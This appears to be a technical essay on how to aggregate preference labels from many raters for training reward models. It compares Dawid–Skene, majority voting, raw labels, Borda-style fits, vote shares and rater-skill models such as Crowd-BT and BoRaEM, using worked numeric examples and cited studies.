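Suppose 30% of raters always choose the longer response. The other 70% judge quality, and each of them independently picks the better response 75% of the time. The longer response is better in 90% of comparisons, and 82.5% of all raters choose it in those cases. In the other 10%, the shorter response is better, and 52.5% of raters choose it. Since most raters choose the better response in both cases, majority vote labels every comparison correctly with enough raters.

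If we run Dawid–Skene on a very large group of these raters, starting from those perfect labels, each member of the bloc gets a weight of 2.20 because the bloc agrees with the labels on 90% of comparisons. The other raters agree on 75% and each get a weight of 1.10. On a comparison where the shorter response is better, the weighted votes of every 100 raters add up as follows.

| Raters | Votes for shorter | Votes for longer | Weighted total |
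|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in the bloc | 0 | 30 | 65.9 for longer |
| 70 others | 52.5 | 17.5 | 38.5 for shorter |

The longer response wins. In the next round, the bloc agrees with every label, so its estimated accuracy rises to 100%, while the other raters' falls to 70%. The labels then stop changing, with 10% of comparisons labeled wrong. Adding more raters of both kinds does not help. Capping the estimated accuracies at 95% does not help either, because the bloc still outweighs everyone else.

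The same thing happens in a small group of ten raters who all label every comparison, three of whom belong to the bloc. The majority vote, with coin tosses for ties, is wrong on 4.6% of comparisons overall and right on 60% of those where the shorter response is better. Starting from these majority labels, Dawid–Skene gives the three bloc members a combined weight of 7.93 and the other seven 7.52. After one round, the bloc outweighs the other seven even when they are unanimous, and the hard label goes to the longer response on every comparison.

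A reward model trained on those labels can fit all of them by scoring length alone. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model towards longer responses, even when most raters would have preferred a shorter one.

A developer couldn't detect the mistake from the answers alone, because raters would have given exactly the same answers if the longer response had always been better and 10% of comparisons had misled most of the people outside the bloc. Telling the two explanations apart would require outside evidence, such as some comparisons with known answers. Majority voting recovers the majority's preference here because it counts votes equally, whereas Dawid–Skene selects the labels that best explain who agrees with whom.

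The example depends on the longer response usually being better. If it is better in only 60% of comparisons, the bloc's weight falls to 0.41 per rater, and every 100 raters contribute 12.2 for the longer response against 38.5 for the shorter one. Dawid–Skene then corrects for the bloc and makes the right label much more secure than the 52.5% majority does. With these raters, the bloc outweighs the others once the longer response is better in more than about 78% of comparisons. A bias is therefore most dangerous when it usually leads to the right answer, because Dawid–Skene then estimates that the raters who rely on it are accurate and gives them more weight.

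AI raters may well share such habits. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) combines AI judges' ratings using reliabilities estimated from the ratings alone, and warns that the result inherits any bias all the judges share. But some dependence between judges seems tolerable. In panels with two judges from the same model family, Ahn's method still matched human ratings better than a plain average did in 96% of cases. However, this method differs from Dawid–Skene, and belonging to the same family is only a rough sign of shared errors.

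Another remedy, from research on human crowds, is to choose the answer that is more popular than expected. Its inventors designed this "surprisingly popular" rule for crowds whose majority is wrong because of a shared bias. Ai and colleagues study a version that estimates the expected popularity from correlations between answers. They prove that when raters err independently, this version gives the right answer a smaller average advantage than majority voting does. A developer would therefore need some reason to suspect a shared bias before using it.

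### Raters with different tastes

Dawid–Skene cannot represent a legitimate difference of opinion. If 70% of raters like detailed answers and 30% like short ones, the model treats the 30% as inaccurate. If the two groups disagree on more than half of the comparisons, it counts the minority's answers as evidence for the opposite label. The hard labels are still correct by the majority's standard, and Theorem 2's condition holds. But the soft labels approach certainty as raters are added, so the aggregated data no longer reflects that 30% of raters had a different preference.

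The labels can also differ from the majority's preference when no single taste is shared by a majority of raters. For example, 100 raters might split into groups of 40, 30 and 30, where members of a group always agree with each other and each group's preferences are independent of the other groups'. Any two groups form a majority, so the majority prefers whichever response at least two groups prefer.

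Starting EM from the majority vote causes no problems. Each rater agrees with the majority on 75% of comparisons, so all raters get the same weight and the algorithm stops at the majority vote. The log-likelihood there is about −57 per comparison.

However, another solution, with a log-likelihood of about −42, treats the group of 40 as always right and the other 60 raters as labeling at random. The labels then follow the largest group and contradict the majority on the quarter of comparisons where the two smaller groups both disagree with the largest. A better optimization algorithm could therefore produce worse labels. Starting EM from the majority vote protects against this, even though it is theoretically the less sophisticated way to start.

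### Difficulty and degrees of quality

Difficulty mostly affects how certain the labels are. Suppose three raters are always right on half of the comparisons and effectively guess on the other half, where the responses are very close. Each rater is right 75% of the time. Two independent raters with that accuracy would agree on 62.5% of comparisons, but these raters agree on 75% because they are all right on the same easy ones. Dawid–Skene can fit this much agreement only by raising everyone's estimated accuracy to 85%.

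The three raters are equally accurate, so the hard label is still the majority vote, but the soft labels are far too confident. When all three raters agree, the soft label assigns their answer a probability of 99.5%, and the answer is right about 90% of the time. When they split two to one, which happens only on the close comparisons, it assigns the majority's answer 85%, and that answer is right about half the time. GLAD's difficulty parameter is meant to address this overconfidence.

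Dawid–Skene also assumes that every item belongs to one of a few classes, but quality usually varies by degree. Ahn works out how much accuracy this assumption loses when AI judges rate single items on a scale. In Ahn's model, each item's quality is continuous, and each judge is more likely to give a high rating when quality is higher. Dawid–Skene instead has one class for each point on the rating scale and scores an item by its expected class. Ahn measures accuracy by the squared correlation between score and true quality, and compares it with the accuracy of an ideal method that is given all the judges' parameters.

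Ahn proves that, as the number of items grows, the accuracy of Dawid–Skene converges to a fixed gap below this ideal. The gap can be zero in special cases, but if it is positive for one set of judges, it is positive for almost all sets in the same region of the model. The table gives the gap for a five-point scale, using judge parameters that Ahn chose.

| Number of judges | Gap, judges equally discriminating | Gap, judges unequal |
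|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0023 | 0.0040 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.055 |

The gap between Dawid–Skene and the ideal method, measured by squared correlation with quality, is tiny for five judges but grows as judges are added. With many judges, Dawid–Skene assigns nearly all the probability to one class for each item, so its scores take only about five values. If quality follows a normal distribution, a score with five values can't have a squared correlation above 0.92 with it, while the ideal method's approaches 1, so the gap should eventually reach at least 0.08.

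This floor is a loss of correlation in AI judges' ratings, and it doesn't imply that any share of preference labels is wrong. A hard label only has to indicate which response is better, not how much better it is. The lost correlation matters more for soft labels, if developers hope to infer the size of a reward difference from them.

Ahn's work is also relevant to datasets that record how strongly raters prefer a response. Suppose there are as many true quality classes as rating categories. With two categories, Ahn proves that Dawid–Skene needs no more items than a model that uses the order of the scale. With five categories, Dawid–Skene needs about 12 times as many items for the same accuracy in Ahn's worked example, because it estimates 20 probabilities per judge instead of five parameters. A developer who treats "slightly better" and "much better" as unrelated classes could need a similar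 increase in items.

Ahn's tests on real ratings fit this pattern. Each test combined five AI judges' ratings of summaries, dialogue responses or translations and compared the result with human ratings. On all three tasks, Dawid–Skene's correlation with the human ratings was lower than a plain average's with only 50 items (0.514 against 0.518 for summaries) but higher with all the items (0.561 against 0.543 for summaries).

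### Hard and soft labels as training targets

Soft labels can also meet the condition for Theorem 2, which is that the probability they give to the wrong answer goes to zero. This happens when every rater leans the right way and the weights are bounded. Dawid–Skene probabilities differ from vote shares in this respect. If ten raters with an estimated accuracy of 70% split seven to three, the vote share is 70%, but the Dawid–Skene probability is 97%. If 100 such raters split 70 to 30, the share is still 70%, but the probability is almost exactly 100%. Training on vote shares is the same as training on raw labels, so adding raters doesn't remove the problem of a wrong link. Training on Dawid–Skene probabilities becomes more like training on hard labels as raters are added.

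With few raters, soft labels protect less against a wrong loss than hard labels do. In the earlier three-response example, seven votes per pair were just enough for a fit to hard majority labels to put A first. To compute soft labels for that example, we assume that all raters are equally accurate. Their rate of agreement with each other then implies an accuracy of about 65%.

Cross-entropy depends on a soft label only through its average. With seven votes, the averages are 51.5% for A over B, 77.9% for B over C and 74.2% for A over C. A's two win rates sum to 1.257 and B's to 1.264, so the fit again ranks B first. A moves ahead at around eleven votes. The soft labels keep some of the raters' disagreement, which is useful if the Bradley-Terry model describes that disagreement correctly. Here it doesn't, so the disagreement distorts the fit as it did with raw labels.

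Cheng and colleagues tested hard and soft labels when the loss is correct. They used simulated raters to label CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small images in ten classes. A trained neural network turned each image into a list of features, and the network's final layer served as the true weights. Each simulated rater chose a class at random, with probabilities given by applying the multiclass logistic curve to the network's scores. Multiplying the scores by a constant made the raters more or less accurate.

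The researchers then fitted separate linear models to the features using all the raw labels, majority labels, and hard and soft labels from both Dawid–Skene and GLAD. They measured how often each model misclassified new images, averaging over 20 runs. Hard labels from Dawid–Skene and GLAD gave fewer errors than majority labels, and soft labels from the two methods gave fewer still. Training on all the raw labels gave fewer errors than training on any kind of consensus label.

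The raw labels had a built-in advantage because the simulated raters followed exactly the curve that the loss assumes. Their disagreement indicated how close each image was to the boundary between classes, and every consensus label discards part of that information. When developers trust their loss, the result therefore supports raw labels over soft ones, and soft labels over hard ones.

It is less clear that the advantage of Dawid–Skene over majority voting would carry over to preferences. As Cheng and colleagues describe the simulation, all the raters in a run follow the same formula, so there are no better raters to find. Dawid–Skene may have gained from learning which of the ten classes raters tend to confuse with each other. With two responses in random order and raters who ignore position, there is no such pattern to learn, and equally skilled raters would get equal weights. (GLAD doesn't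 model confusions between particular classes, so its gain needs some other explanation.)

The experiment also doesn't test a misspecified loss. Cheng and Duchi's simulation uses a wrong link but aggregates labels only by majority vote. So neither experiment shows whether Dawid–Skene labels, hard or soft, keep a fitted model correct when the loss is wrong.

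## What consensus labels cost

A hard consensus label replaces five raters' answers with one. In the simulated image-labelling experiment above, where the loss was correct, fitting to all the raw labels beat fitting to any kind of consensus label. Cheng and colleagues also worked out how large this advantage is in theory and how it changes when the loss is wrong.

### How fast the fitted direction improves

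If the feature differences are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, raw labels and majority labels both give the right direction with unlimited comparisons. With n comparisons, they differ only in the amount of random error. The variance of the fitted direction falls as 1/n in every case. Cheng and colleagues show how the results depend on m, the number of raters per comparison, when m is large.

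| | Raw labels | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the direction, correct loss | falls as 1/m | falls as 1/√m |
| Variance of the direction, wrong loss | levels off | falls as 1/√m |
| Length of the fitted reward vector | stays about the same | grows as √m |

A fit to majority labels improves more slowly than a fit to raw votes because only near-tied comparisons add new information. If 95% of raters prefer response a, the majority label will almost certainly be a. That label shows that the reward difference is positive, but every direction close to the true one already implies this. The raw votes also show roughly how large the difference is, which narrows down the direction further.

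A majority label from m raters is informative only if the vote could have gone either way, which requires the share of raters preferring response a to be within about 1/√m of one half. Suppose the true reward differences have a standard deviation of 2 and raters follow the logistic curve. A single rater then has more than a 5% chance of picking the worse response on 86% of comparisons. That figure falls to 53% for a majority vote of five raters and 13% for a majority vote of 101.

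About 1/√m of the comparisons are therefore close enough to matter. Each of these gives roughly as much information as a fixed fraction of its m votes, so the total grows as n × (1/√m) × m = n√m, whereas the information in raw labels grows as nm. Cheng and colleagues prove that when raters follow the logistic curve, no method of fitting to majority labels can improve on this rate, so a better loss cannot recover the information lost in aggregation.

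The exact rate depends on how common near-ties are. If they are very common, majority labels do almost as well as raw ones. If they are rare enough, adding raters makes the fitted direction less stable, because hardly any comparisons are left to determine it.

When the loss is wrong, the advantage that majority labels seem to have in the table may appear only when m, the number of raters per comparison, is enormous. With raw labels, the variance has the form (A + B/m)/n, where A comes from the mismatch between the curves and B from the randomness of individual answers. In the earlier example, where raters guess on 20% of comparisons, A is about 0.0007 and B about 0.19. With five raters per comparison, A, which more raters cannot reduce, contributes less than 2% of the variance. Majority labels give a lower variance than raw labels only when more than 20,000 people judge each comparison. A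 more serious mismatch would lower that number, but for panels of three to five, random answers are usually a bigger problem than the mismatch.

### The same budget spent on new comparisons

These rates apply when m grows and n stays fixed, so the total number of labels grows too. A developer usually has a fixed budget of N = nm labels and has to choose between more comparisons and more raters per comparison.

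Substituting n = N/m into the rates shows how the variance depends on m when the total number of labels, N, is fixed. With raw labels and a correct loss, the variance is proportional to 1/N for any m. With raw labels and a wrong loss, it is (Am + B)/N, which increases with m. With majority labels, it scales as √m/N under either loss. One label on each of N comparisons therefore gives the lowest variance whether or not the loss is correct, although repeated raw labels do equally well when it is correct.

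The √m rate holds only for large m, but Cheng and colleagues' formulas for any m lead to the same conclusion with five votes. The table shows the variance relative to one label per comparison, again with true reward differences of standard deviation 2. The wrong loss is the logistic loss, used when raters guess on 20% of comparisons.

| | Same number of comparisons | Same number of labels |
|---|---|---|
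| Correct loss, five raw labels | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Correct loss, majority of five | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| Wrong loss, five raw labels | 0.20 | 1.01 |
| Wrong loss, majority of five | 0.32 | 1.6 |

Suppose there are 100 features and a budget of 100,000 labels. With a correct loss, a reward model fitted to single labels on 100,000 comparisons misorders about 1.3% of new pairs, while one fitted to the majority of five labels on each of 20,000 comparisons misorders about 1.9%. With the wrong loss, the figures are about 1.8% and 2.3%.

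Voting can still be the better choice if a wrong loss also biases the direction, which can happen when the features don't meet the Gaussian assumption. More comparisons reduce variance but not this bias. In the example with 100,000 labels and a wrong loss, if majorities of five removed the bias completely, the benefit would outweigh the added variance once the bias exceeded about 2.5°. With a million labels, the threshold would fall to about 0.8°, so the case for voting gets stronger as the budget grows. But five votes may remove very little of the bias. In the accuracy and formatting example, the fitted vector stayed 84° from the true one.

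Voting also makes sense when new comparisons are scarce. For general chat, a developer can produce another prompt and two responses almost for free, and a rater takes about as long to read a new pair as an old one. But prompts from a narrow field, such as real questions to a hospital, may be limited in number, and once they are all labeled, the developer can only spend more of the budget on extra raters. Estimating raters' accuracy also requires several raters to label some of the same comparisons, but a developer could do this for a subset and spend the rest of the budget on new comparisons.

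### Rewards that are too large

A reward model fitted to majority labels estimates the probability that a panel's majority prefers a response. That probability is more extreme than the share of individuals who prefer it, so the fitted reward differences are too large. Cheng and colleagues prove that they grow in proportion to √m, where m is the number of votes per label. With Gaussian features and raters who follow the logistic curve, the constant is π/√12, so the fitted vector is about 0.91√m times its true length. That is about 1.6 times the true length with three votes, twice with five, and nine times with 100.

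A developer who knows m and the raters' true link can correct for this. Cheng and colleagues show that without that knowledge, the length can't be recovered from majority labels. For any other length, some link would have produced exactly the same labels, so more comparisons don't help.

With a limited dataset, the reward model's loss may have no minimum. If some θ orders every labelled pair correctly, the data are called separable, and scaling θ up always lowers the loss. Raw labels often prevent this because dissenting answers raise the loss when reward differences are very large, but majority voting deletes those answers. The risk is greatest when there are many features. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, some linear reward fits any set of majority labels on 4,096 comparisons, as long as the feature differences are linearly independent. Developers can stop training early or penalize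 large weights, but the size of the rewards then depends on those settings as well as on what the raters preferred.

This matters because reinforcement learning depends on the size of reward differences as well as their order. Developers usually penalize the policy (the language model in training) for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training. With the standard penalty, the best policy π is

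π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the strength of the penalty. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, their true reward difference is 1, and β is 1. The new policy gives the better response 73% of the time. If majorities of five double the reward difference, this rises to 88%, and with majorities of 100 it is 99.99%. Halpern and colleagues note that when the penalty is weak, even a small reward gap can shift a lot of probability, so aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become serious in the policy.

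Some developers will compensate for this inflation without realizing it, because they choose β by watching how far the policy moves. That works if voting multiplies every reward difference by the same factor, as in the Gaussian case. The factor varies when a flexible reward model fits each pair separately. With five votes, a true difference of 0.5 becomes 0.95 (1.9 times as large) and a difference of 3 becomes 6.9 (2.3 times as large), so increasing β cannot correct both. Inflation also distorts the balance if a developer adds this reward to another one, such as a separate safety score. It doesn't affect methods that use only the ranking, such as generating several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one.

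### Experiments with human labels

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on two image datasets with many human labels per image. BlueBirds has 108 photographs of two similar species, the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak, each labeled by 39 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers used a pretrained neural network to turn each photograph into 25 features, then fitted logistic regressions to the raw labels and to the majority labels of 1 to 35 workers. They repeated this 100 times, testing on photographs left out of the fit.

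Both methods misclassified fewer images as they used more workers, but raw labels gave significantly lower error. Raw labels also gave better calibration, measured as the gap between the predicted log-odds and the log-odds of the workers' votes.

The test scored each prediction by the share of workers who disagreed with it, and those workers were often wrong. Their majority vote named the wrong species for 24% of the same photographs in the comparison with Dawid–Skene above. The experiment therefore shows that raw labels are better for predicting what people will say, which is also the aim when fitting a reward model to preferences, but it doesn't show that they are better for identifying birds. The test is also small, with only 108 photographs and 25 features.

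The other dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 images in ten classes, with about 50 labels per image. The researchers turned it into ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image shows a cat. More than 80% of the images had unanimous labels, and the two methods performed about equally well on the full dataset. The researchers therefore restricted the test to 441 images on which at most 90% of people agreed. On these, raw labels again gave lower classification error and better calibration. Selecting images with disagreement favours raw labels, since the two methods use the same information on unanimous images. But raters often disagree about responses, so preference data resembles the 441 images more than the full dataset.

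Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, got a different result on the full CIFAR-10H dataset. They trained whole neural networks and measured accuracy on held-out images. With three labels per image and the usual cross-entropy loss, networks trained on majority labels were right 80.9% of the time and those trained on separate labels 76.8%. With 49 labels per image, the gap was smaller, at 81.7% accuracy for majority labels and 80.8% for separate labels. A version of Dawid–Skene's EM approach that estimates a weight for each rater did about as well as majority voting.

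The two studies use different images, models and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other. Label accuracy matters more when each image has a correct class that most people recognize, because a dissenting label is then probably a mistake, and removing mistakes helps. When people really are divided, the model has to predict their disagreement too.

Wei and colleagues also recommend, as a general rule, keeping labels separate when raters make many errors or when each example has few raters. Their theory compares upper bounds on the error of the two methods. Aggregation lowers the part of the bound that comes from wrong labels, while separate labels can lower the part that comes from limited data. Aggregation helps less when raters are few or very unreliable, because voting then removes few errors.

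Their condition for preferring separate labels turns out to be strict, however. For the standard loss, it can hold only if voting reduces the share of wrong labels by less than

√(log(1/δ) / 2n),

where 1 − δ is the confidence level of the bound. With 10,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, this is 1.2 percentage points. If each rater is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of five is wrong only 5.8% of the time, a reduction of 14 points. The bound would therefore favour voting on most preference datasets, even with small panels. But it counts every wrong raw label as harmful, and raw labels with random errors often lead to the correct ranking anyway. A comparison of worst-case bounds need not reveal which method does better in practice.

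Their experiments only partly support the rule. On CIFAR-10 images with simulated errors, separate labels did better when errors were frequent or raters were few. Separate labels also did better on two small datasets with six and ten classes. On two small datasets with only two classes, the case closest to preferences, aggregation tended to do better. Their suggested explanation is that voting removes errors more effectively with only two possible answers.

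As a real example with many errors and few raters, the paper uses CIFAR-10N, where each image has three human labels and about 18% of the labels are wrong. Separate labels gave an accuracy of 89.8% and majority labels 89.5%. The paper mistakenly calls this difference statistically significant, but the p-value is 0.71, so a difference this large could easily be due to chance. By contrast, the advantage of aggregation on CIFAR-10H is significant.

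### Whether the majority is the right target

So far, a correct reward has meant one that agrees with the majority on every pair. When every pair appears equally often, a reward fit to raw labels instead ranks responses by their Borda count (average win rate), which may still be a sensible target.

Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses to a prompt A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to each of the others, so a reward that follows the majority ranks A first. But B has the highest total win rate, 1.45 against 1.10 for A and 0.45 for C, so the reward fitted to the raw labels ranks B first, with a reward about 0.53 higher than A's.

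There is a good argument for B. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of raters rank A last. A company that must give all its users the same answer may prefer one that nobody strongly objects to. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities. They also give the usual objection that such a rule can reward bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

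Now suppose C is a copy of B with a typo. Everyone prefers B to C, and the 45% who prefer B to A also prefer C to A. The rankings are the same as before, but there is no longer a good reason to rank B first. The raw fit does so only because the dataset includes C. Without C, A would beat B by 55% to 45% and the raw fit would rank A first.

Near-copies are common in preference data because a language model asked the same question several times often gives the same answer in slightly different words. Borda counts depend on the number of such copies, whereas a majority vote between A and B doesn't depend on which other responses are in the dataset. Borda can also fail to choose a response that beats every other one head to head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the known faults that reward models inherit from it.

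*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points out that Borda also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% who prefer A pretended to like C better than B, B's total would fall to 0.90 and A would come first. With majority labels they wouldn't need to lie, because A already wins both of its contests. The other 45% couldn't stop A from winning by lying, since they already vote against it on both pairs.

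A developer who wants the majority's ranking may need far more votes than usual to get it. In this example, the fit still ranks B above A when each label is the majority of five votes, and it takes 19 votes per pair to reverse that order. A small panel can therefore have the drawbacks of voting without changing the fitted ranking.

Neither target reflects how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that helps students apply to college. Low-income students need to know about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, but most users have higher incomes and prefer answers that leave it out. Suppose 80% of raters are in the second group, and the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and −1 point to everyone else, who find it annoying. Including it then has an average benefit of 1.2 points, but the majority and the Borda count both favour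 leaving it out.

The same paper proves that no algorithm can always rank responses by their average value to the raters, even with unlimited comparisons, because a comparison shows which response someone prefers but not by how much. A response's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each rater's ranking, so a response that would change someone's life may count only slightly more than one that person mildly likes. This can also be an advantage, because a small group with extreme preferences cannot dominate the result. Under mild conditions, the Borda ranking is the same as the ranking by average value if rater noise is independent and identically distributed across responses.

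Consensus labels make things worse for the minority in the Pell Grant example, even though they produce the same ranking as raw labels. Suppose the reference policy mentions the grant half the time and β is 1. With raw labels, the fitted reward difference is log 4, and the trained policy mentions the grant 20% of the time, which equals the share of raters who wanted it. With labels from majority votes of five raters, the policy mentions it 5.8% of the time, and with votes of 25, only 0.04%.

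However, raw labels offer limited protection. A policy that mentions the grant at random would still omit it from four out of five answers to low-income students. The protection also depends on the penalty. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that without a penalty, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda count, so the policy would never mention the grant.

The best training target depends partly on why raters disagree. If they are checking whether a proof is correct, the minority is usually mistaken, and there is little reason for a reward model to reflect its view. There is more reason to do so when raters are choosing between long and short answers, because a minority preference about length usually isn't a mistake. Most preference datasets contain both kinds of disagreement, often within the same comparison.

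### Training on vote shares

Developers who want to keep the disagreement can train on the share of raters who preferred each response. With the Bradley-Terry loss, this is the same as training on the raw labels, so it has the same advantages and the same vulnerability to a wrong link function. However, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry reward can express disagreement only by shrinking the reward difference. A 50–50 split gives a difference of zero, whether the two responses are almost identical or one is a joke that half the raters love and the other half find offensive.

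One way to separate these cases is to give each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. If the rewards of a and b are independent and normally distributed with means r_a and r_b and standard deviations s_a and s_b, then

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((r_a − r_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A divisive response has a large standard deviation. This is a version of the Thurstone–Mosteller model in which the amount of noise varies between responses.

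Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this idea, along with a version that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward values, on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include which standard a rater had used. They then gave the reward model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a language model into giving harmful answers, and measured how often it scored the harmful response above the safe one.

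An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A model that predicted a distribution over a fixed set of reward values did worse, at 32%, when each response was scored by its average reward. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced the rate to 13%, because harmful but helpful responses had a wide spread of rewards and this cautious score penalized them. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. If some raters had judged each pair on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, majority labels would have hidden much of the disagreement that made this improvement possible.

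Learning the spread from comparisons alone is difficult, however, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot determine the scale of either. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two rough quality judgments for each response, one on whether it clears a low bar and one on whether it clears a high bar. The chances of clearing the two bars give two equations, which are enough to find the mean and the standard deviation. These judgments can come from people, but in the experiments they came from other reward models or AI judges, so any bias in those sources could enter the new reward.

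*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several weighted reward functions instead of one. The aim is for the total weight of the functions that rank a above b to equal the share of raters who prefer a to b. In an earlier example, three quarters of raters ranked three responses A, B, C and the rest ranked them in reverse, and no single reward function with a strictly increasing link could match the 75% shares on all three pairs. Two reward functions with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 match them exactly. This method doesn't assume any link function, because it uses only the order in which each reward function ranks the responses.

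The method also does not require developers to know which rater gave which answer or to sort raters into groups. The drawback is that different populations can produce the same vote shares, so the reward functions need not correspond to the views of any real group. Finding a collection of reward functions that matches the vote shares perfectly becomes computationally hard as the number of responses grows, even for a single prompt with exact vote shares. But a small collection can provably come close. A number of functions proportional to 1/ε is enough to get the average squared error below ε. The method builds the collection one function at a time, training each new function on the errors that the previous ones left.

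In their experiments, these collections matched the vote shares better than the best possible single ranking would. A single ranking is a fairly weak baseline because it in effect predicts that all raters agree on every pair. If 60% prefer a, even a ranking that puts a first has a squared error of 0.16, while a single Bradley-Terry reward that implied a probability of 60% would have none.

Small panels also make vote shares hard to measure. If 60% of the population prefers a, the share among four raters has a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. A model with the right probability would still show an average squared error of 0.06 against such data. This sampling noise adds the same amount to the expected error of every model tested on the same comparisons, so developers can still tell which of two models is better, but the measured error overstates how far each one is from the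 population's preferences.

Using several reward functions also requires more training, since each one needs its own policy. A developer can then show users several answers, let them choose the policy they prefer, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight. Random selection would still give many low-income students an answer that doesn't mention the Pell Grant, but a student who could choose a policy could get that information every time.

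## Modelling the raters inside the reward loss

Aggregating labels into a consensus discards dissenting votes, and training on raw labels leaves the reward model vulnerable to a misspecified link function. A developer can also keep every raw label and estimate a skill parameter for each rater jointly with the reward. Each rater's estimated skill then determines how much their labels affect the reward, and the developer doesn't have to choose a winner for each comparison before training.

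Dawid–Skene can estimate raters' error rates only from comparisons that several of them labelled. Estimating the error rates jointly with a reward function can work even if each comparison has only one label. The same responses or features appear in many comparisons, so a rater's answers can be checked against other people's choices on related pairs.

### Two models of a rater's mistakes

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, compare the main models of this kind. The best known is Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013. With Δ as the reward difference between a and b, rater j follows the reward with probability ηⱼ and reverses it otherwise:

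P(j prefers a) = ηⱼ σ(Δ) + (1 − ηⱼ) σ(−Δ).

A rater with η = 1 obeys the Bradley-Terry model, one with η = ½ guesses, and one with η = 0 tends to pick the worse response. The main alternative multiplies the reward difference by a skill βⱼ:

P(j prefers a) = σ(βⱼ Δ).

This is the Boltzmann-rational model, also known as HBTL (heterogeneous Bradley-Terry-Luce). Another version uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains that such models give little weight to raters with very low skill, because their answers are nearly random.

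The two formulas differ most on easy pairs. Take a Crowd-BT rater with η = 0.9 and a Boltzmann rater with β = 0.78. At a reward difference of 1, both pick the worse response about 32% of the time. At a difference of 6, the Crowd-BT rater still picks it 10% of the time, compared with 1% for the Boltzmann rater. Crowd-BT therefore suits raters who misread the instructions or click without looking, since they make those mistakes however obvious the answer is. If raters pay attention but have trouble telling similar responses apart, the Boltzmann model fits better.

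Each formula exactly matches one of the misspecifications from earlier sections. Raters who guess on 20% of comparisons are Crowd-BT raters with η = 0.9, because 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.1σ(−Δ) equals 0.1 + 0.8σ(Δ). Raters with different temperatures are Boltzmann raters whose skill is one divided by the temperature. A developer who picks the wrong formula still has a misspecified loss.

Crowd-BT also limits the damage from careless answers. If the reward model scores the chosen response 6 below the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry loss is 6.0, but the Crowd-BT loss with η = 0.9 is 2.3 and can't go any higher. But a loss with a ceiling isn't convex, so training can get stuck at a poor solution. When data are sparse, a response that wins all its comparisons can also get an infinite reward. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues describe Crowd-BT's remedy in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction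 of biases* (2019), which is to add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item.

Their own model, FactorBT, accounts for position bias. In this model, a rater follows the reward with some probability and otherwise chooses based on features that should be irrelevant, such as which item is on the left. Each rater has a separate sensitivity to these features.

### How BoRaEM fits skills and rewards together

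In the Boltzmann model, skill multiplies reward, so the likelihood can have several peaks. Shejole and colleagues fit the model with BoRaEM, which uses expectation-maximization, as Dawid–Skene does. Its hidden quantities are auxiliary random variables, one for each label, rather than the true answers. These variables follow a Pólya–Gamma distribution, which makes the log-likelihood quadratic in βⱼΔ once their values are known.

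1. Start every reward at zero and every skill at 0.8.
2. For each label, let d be the current reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let v = βⱼd. Give the label the weight κ = tanh(v/2) / (2v), or ¼ if v is zero.
3. Alternate between two updates. With the skills fixed, solve a system of linear equations for the rewards. With the rewards fixed, set each rater's skill to βⱼ = Σd / (2Σκd²), summing over that rater's labels.
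4. Shift the rewards to average zero and rescale them to a standard size, adjusting the skills to match. Return to step 2 until the likelihood stops improving.

The rescaling is necessary because doubling all the rewards and halving all the skills changes no probabilities. Reversing the sign of every reward and every skill doesn't change them either, so fitting the model requires assuming, as with Dawid–Skene, that the crowd is usually right.

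BoRaEM also pulls each skill towards zero, most strongly for raters with few labels. Suppose the rewards in every pair differ by 1 and a rater picks the better response 80% of the time. The estimated skill would be 1.39 without this pull, but is 0.90 after ten labels and 1.31 after a hundred. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also combines rater quality with simple EM updates in a fully Bayesian version of Bradley-Terry.

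Each round of BoRaEM raises the likelihood until small changes no longer help, though a better solution may exist elsewhere. For a single round, Shejole and colleagues prove the stronger result that every local solution of step 3 is close to the best one. But the theorem assumes that all rewards lie within 0.1 of zero, so even a rater with a skill of 1 would pick the better item at most 55% of the time. It also requires the number of comparisons to grow with the number of raters times the number of items. In their larger dataset that product is 37 million, but there are only about 250,000 comparisons. The case for the algorithm therefore rests on its experiments.

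### Small gains, until spammers arrive

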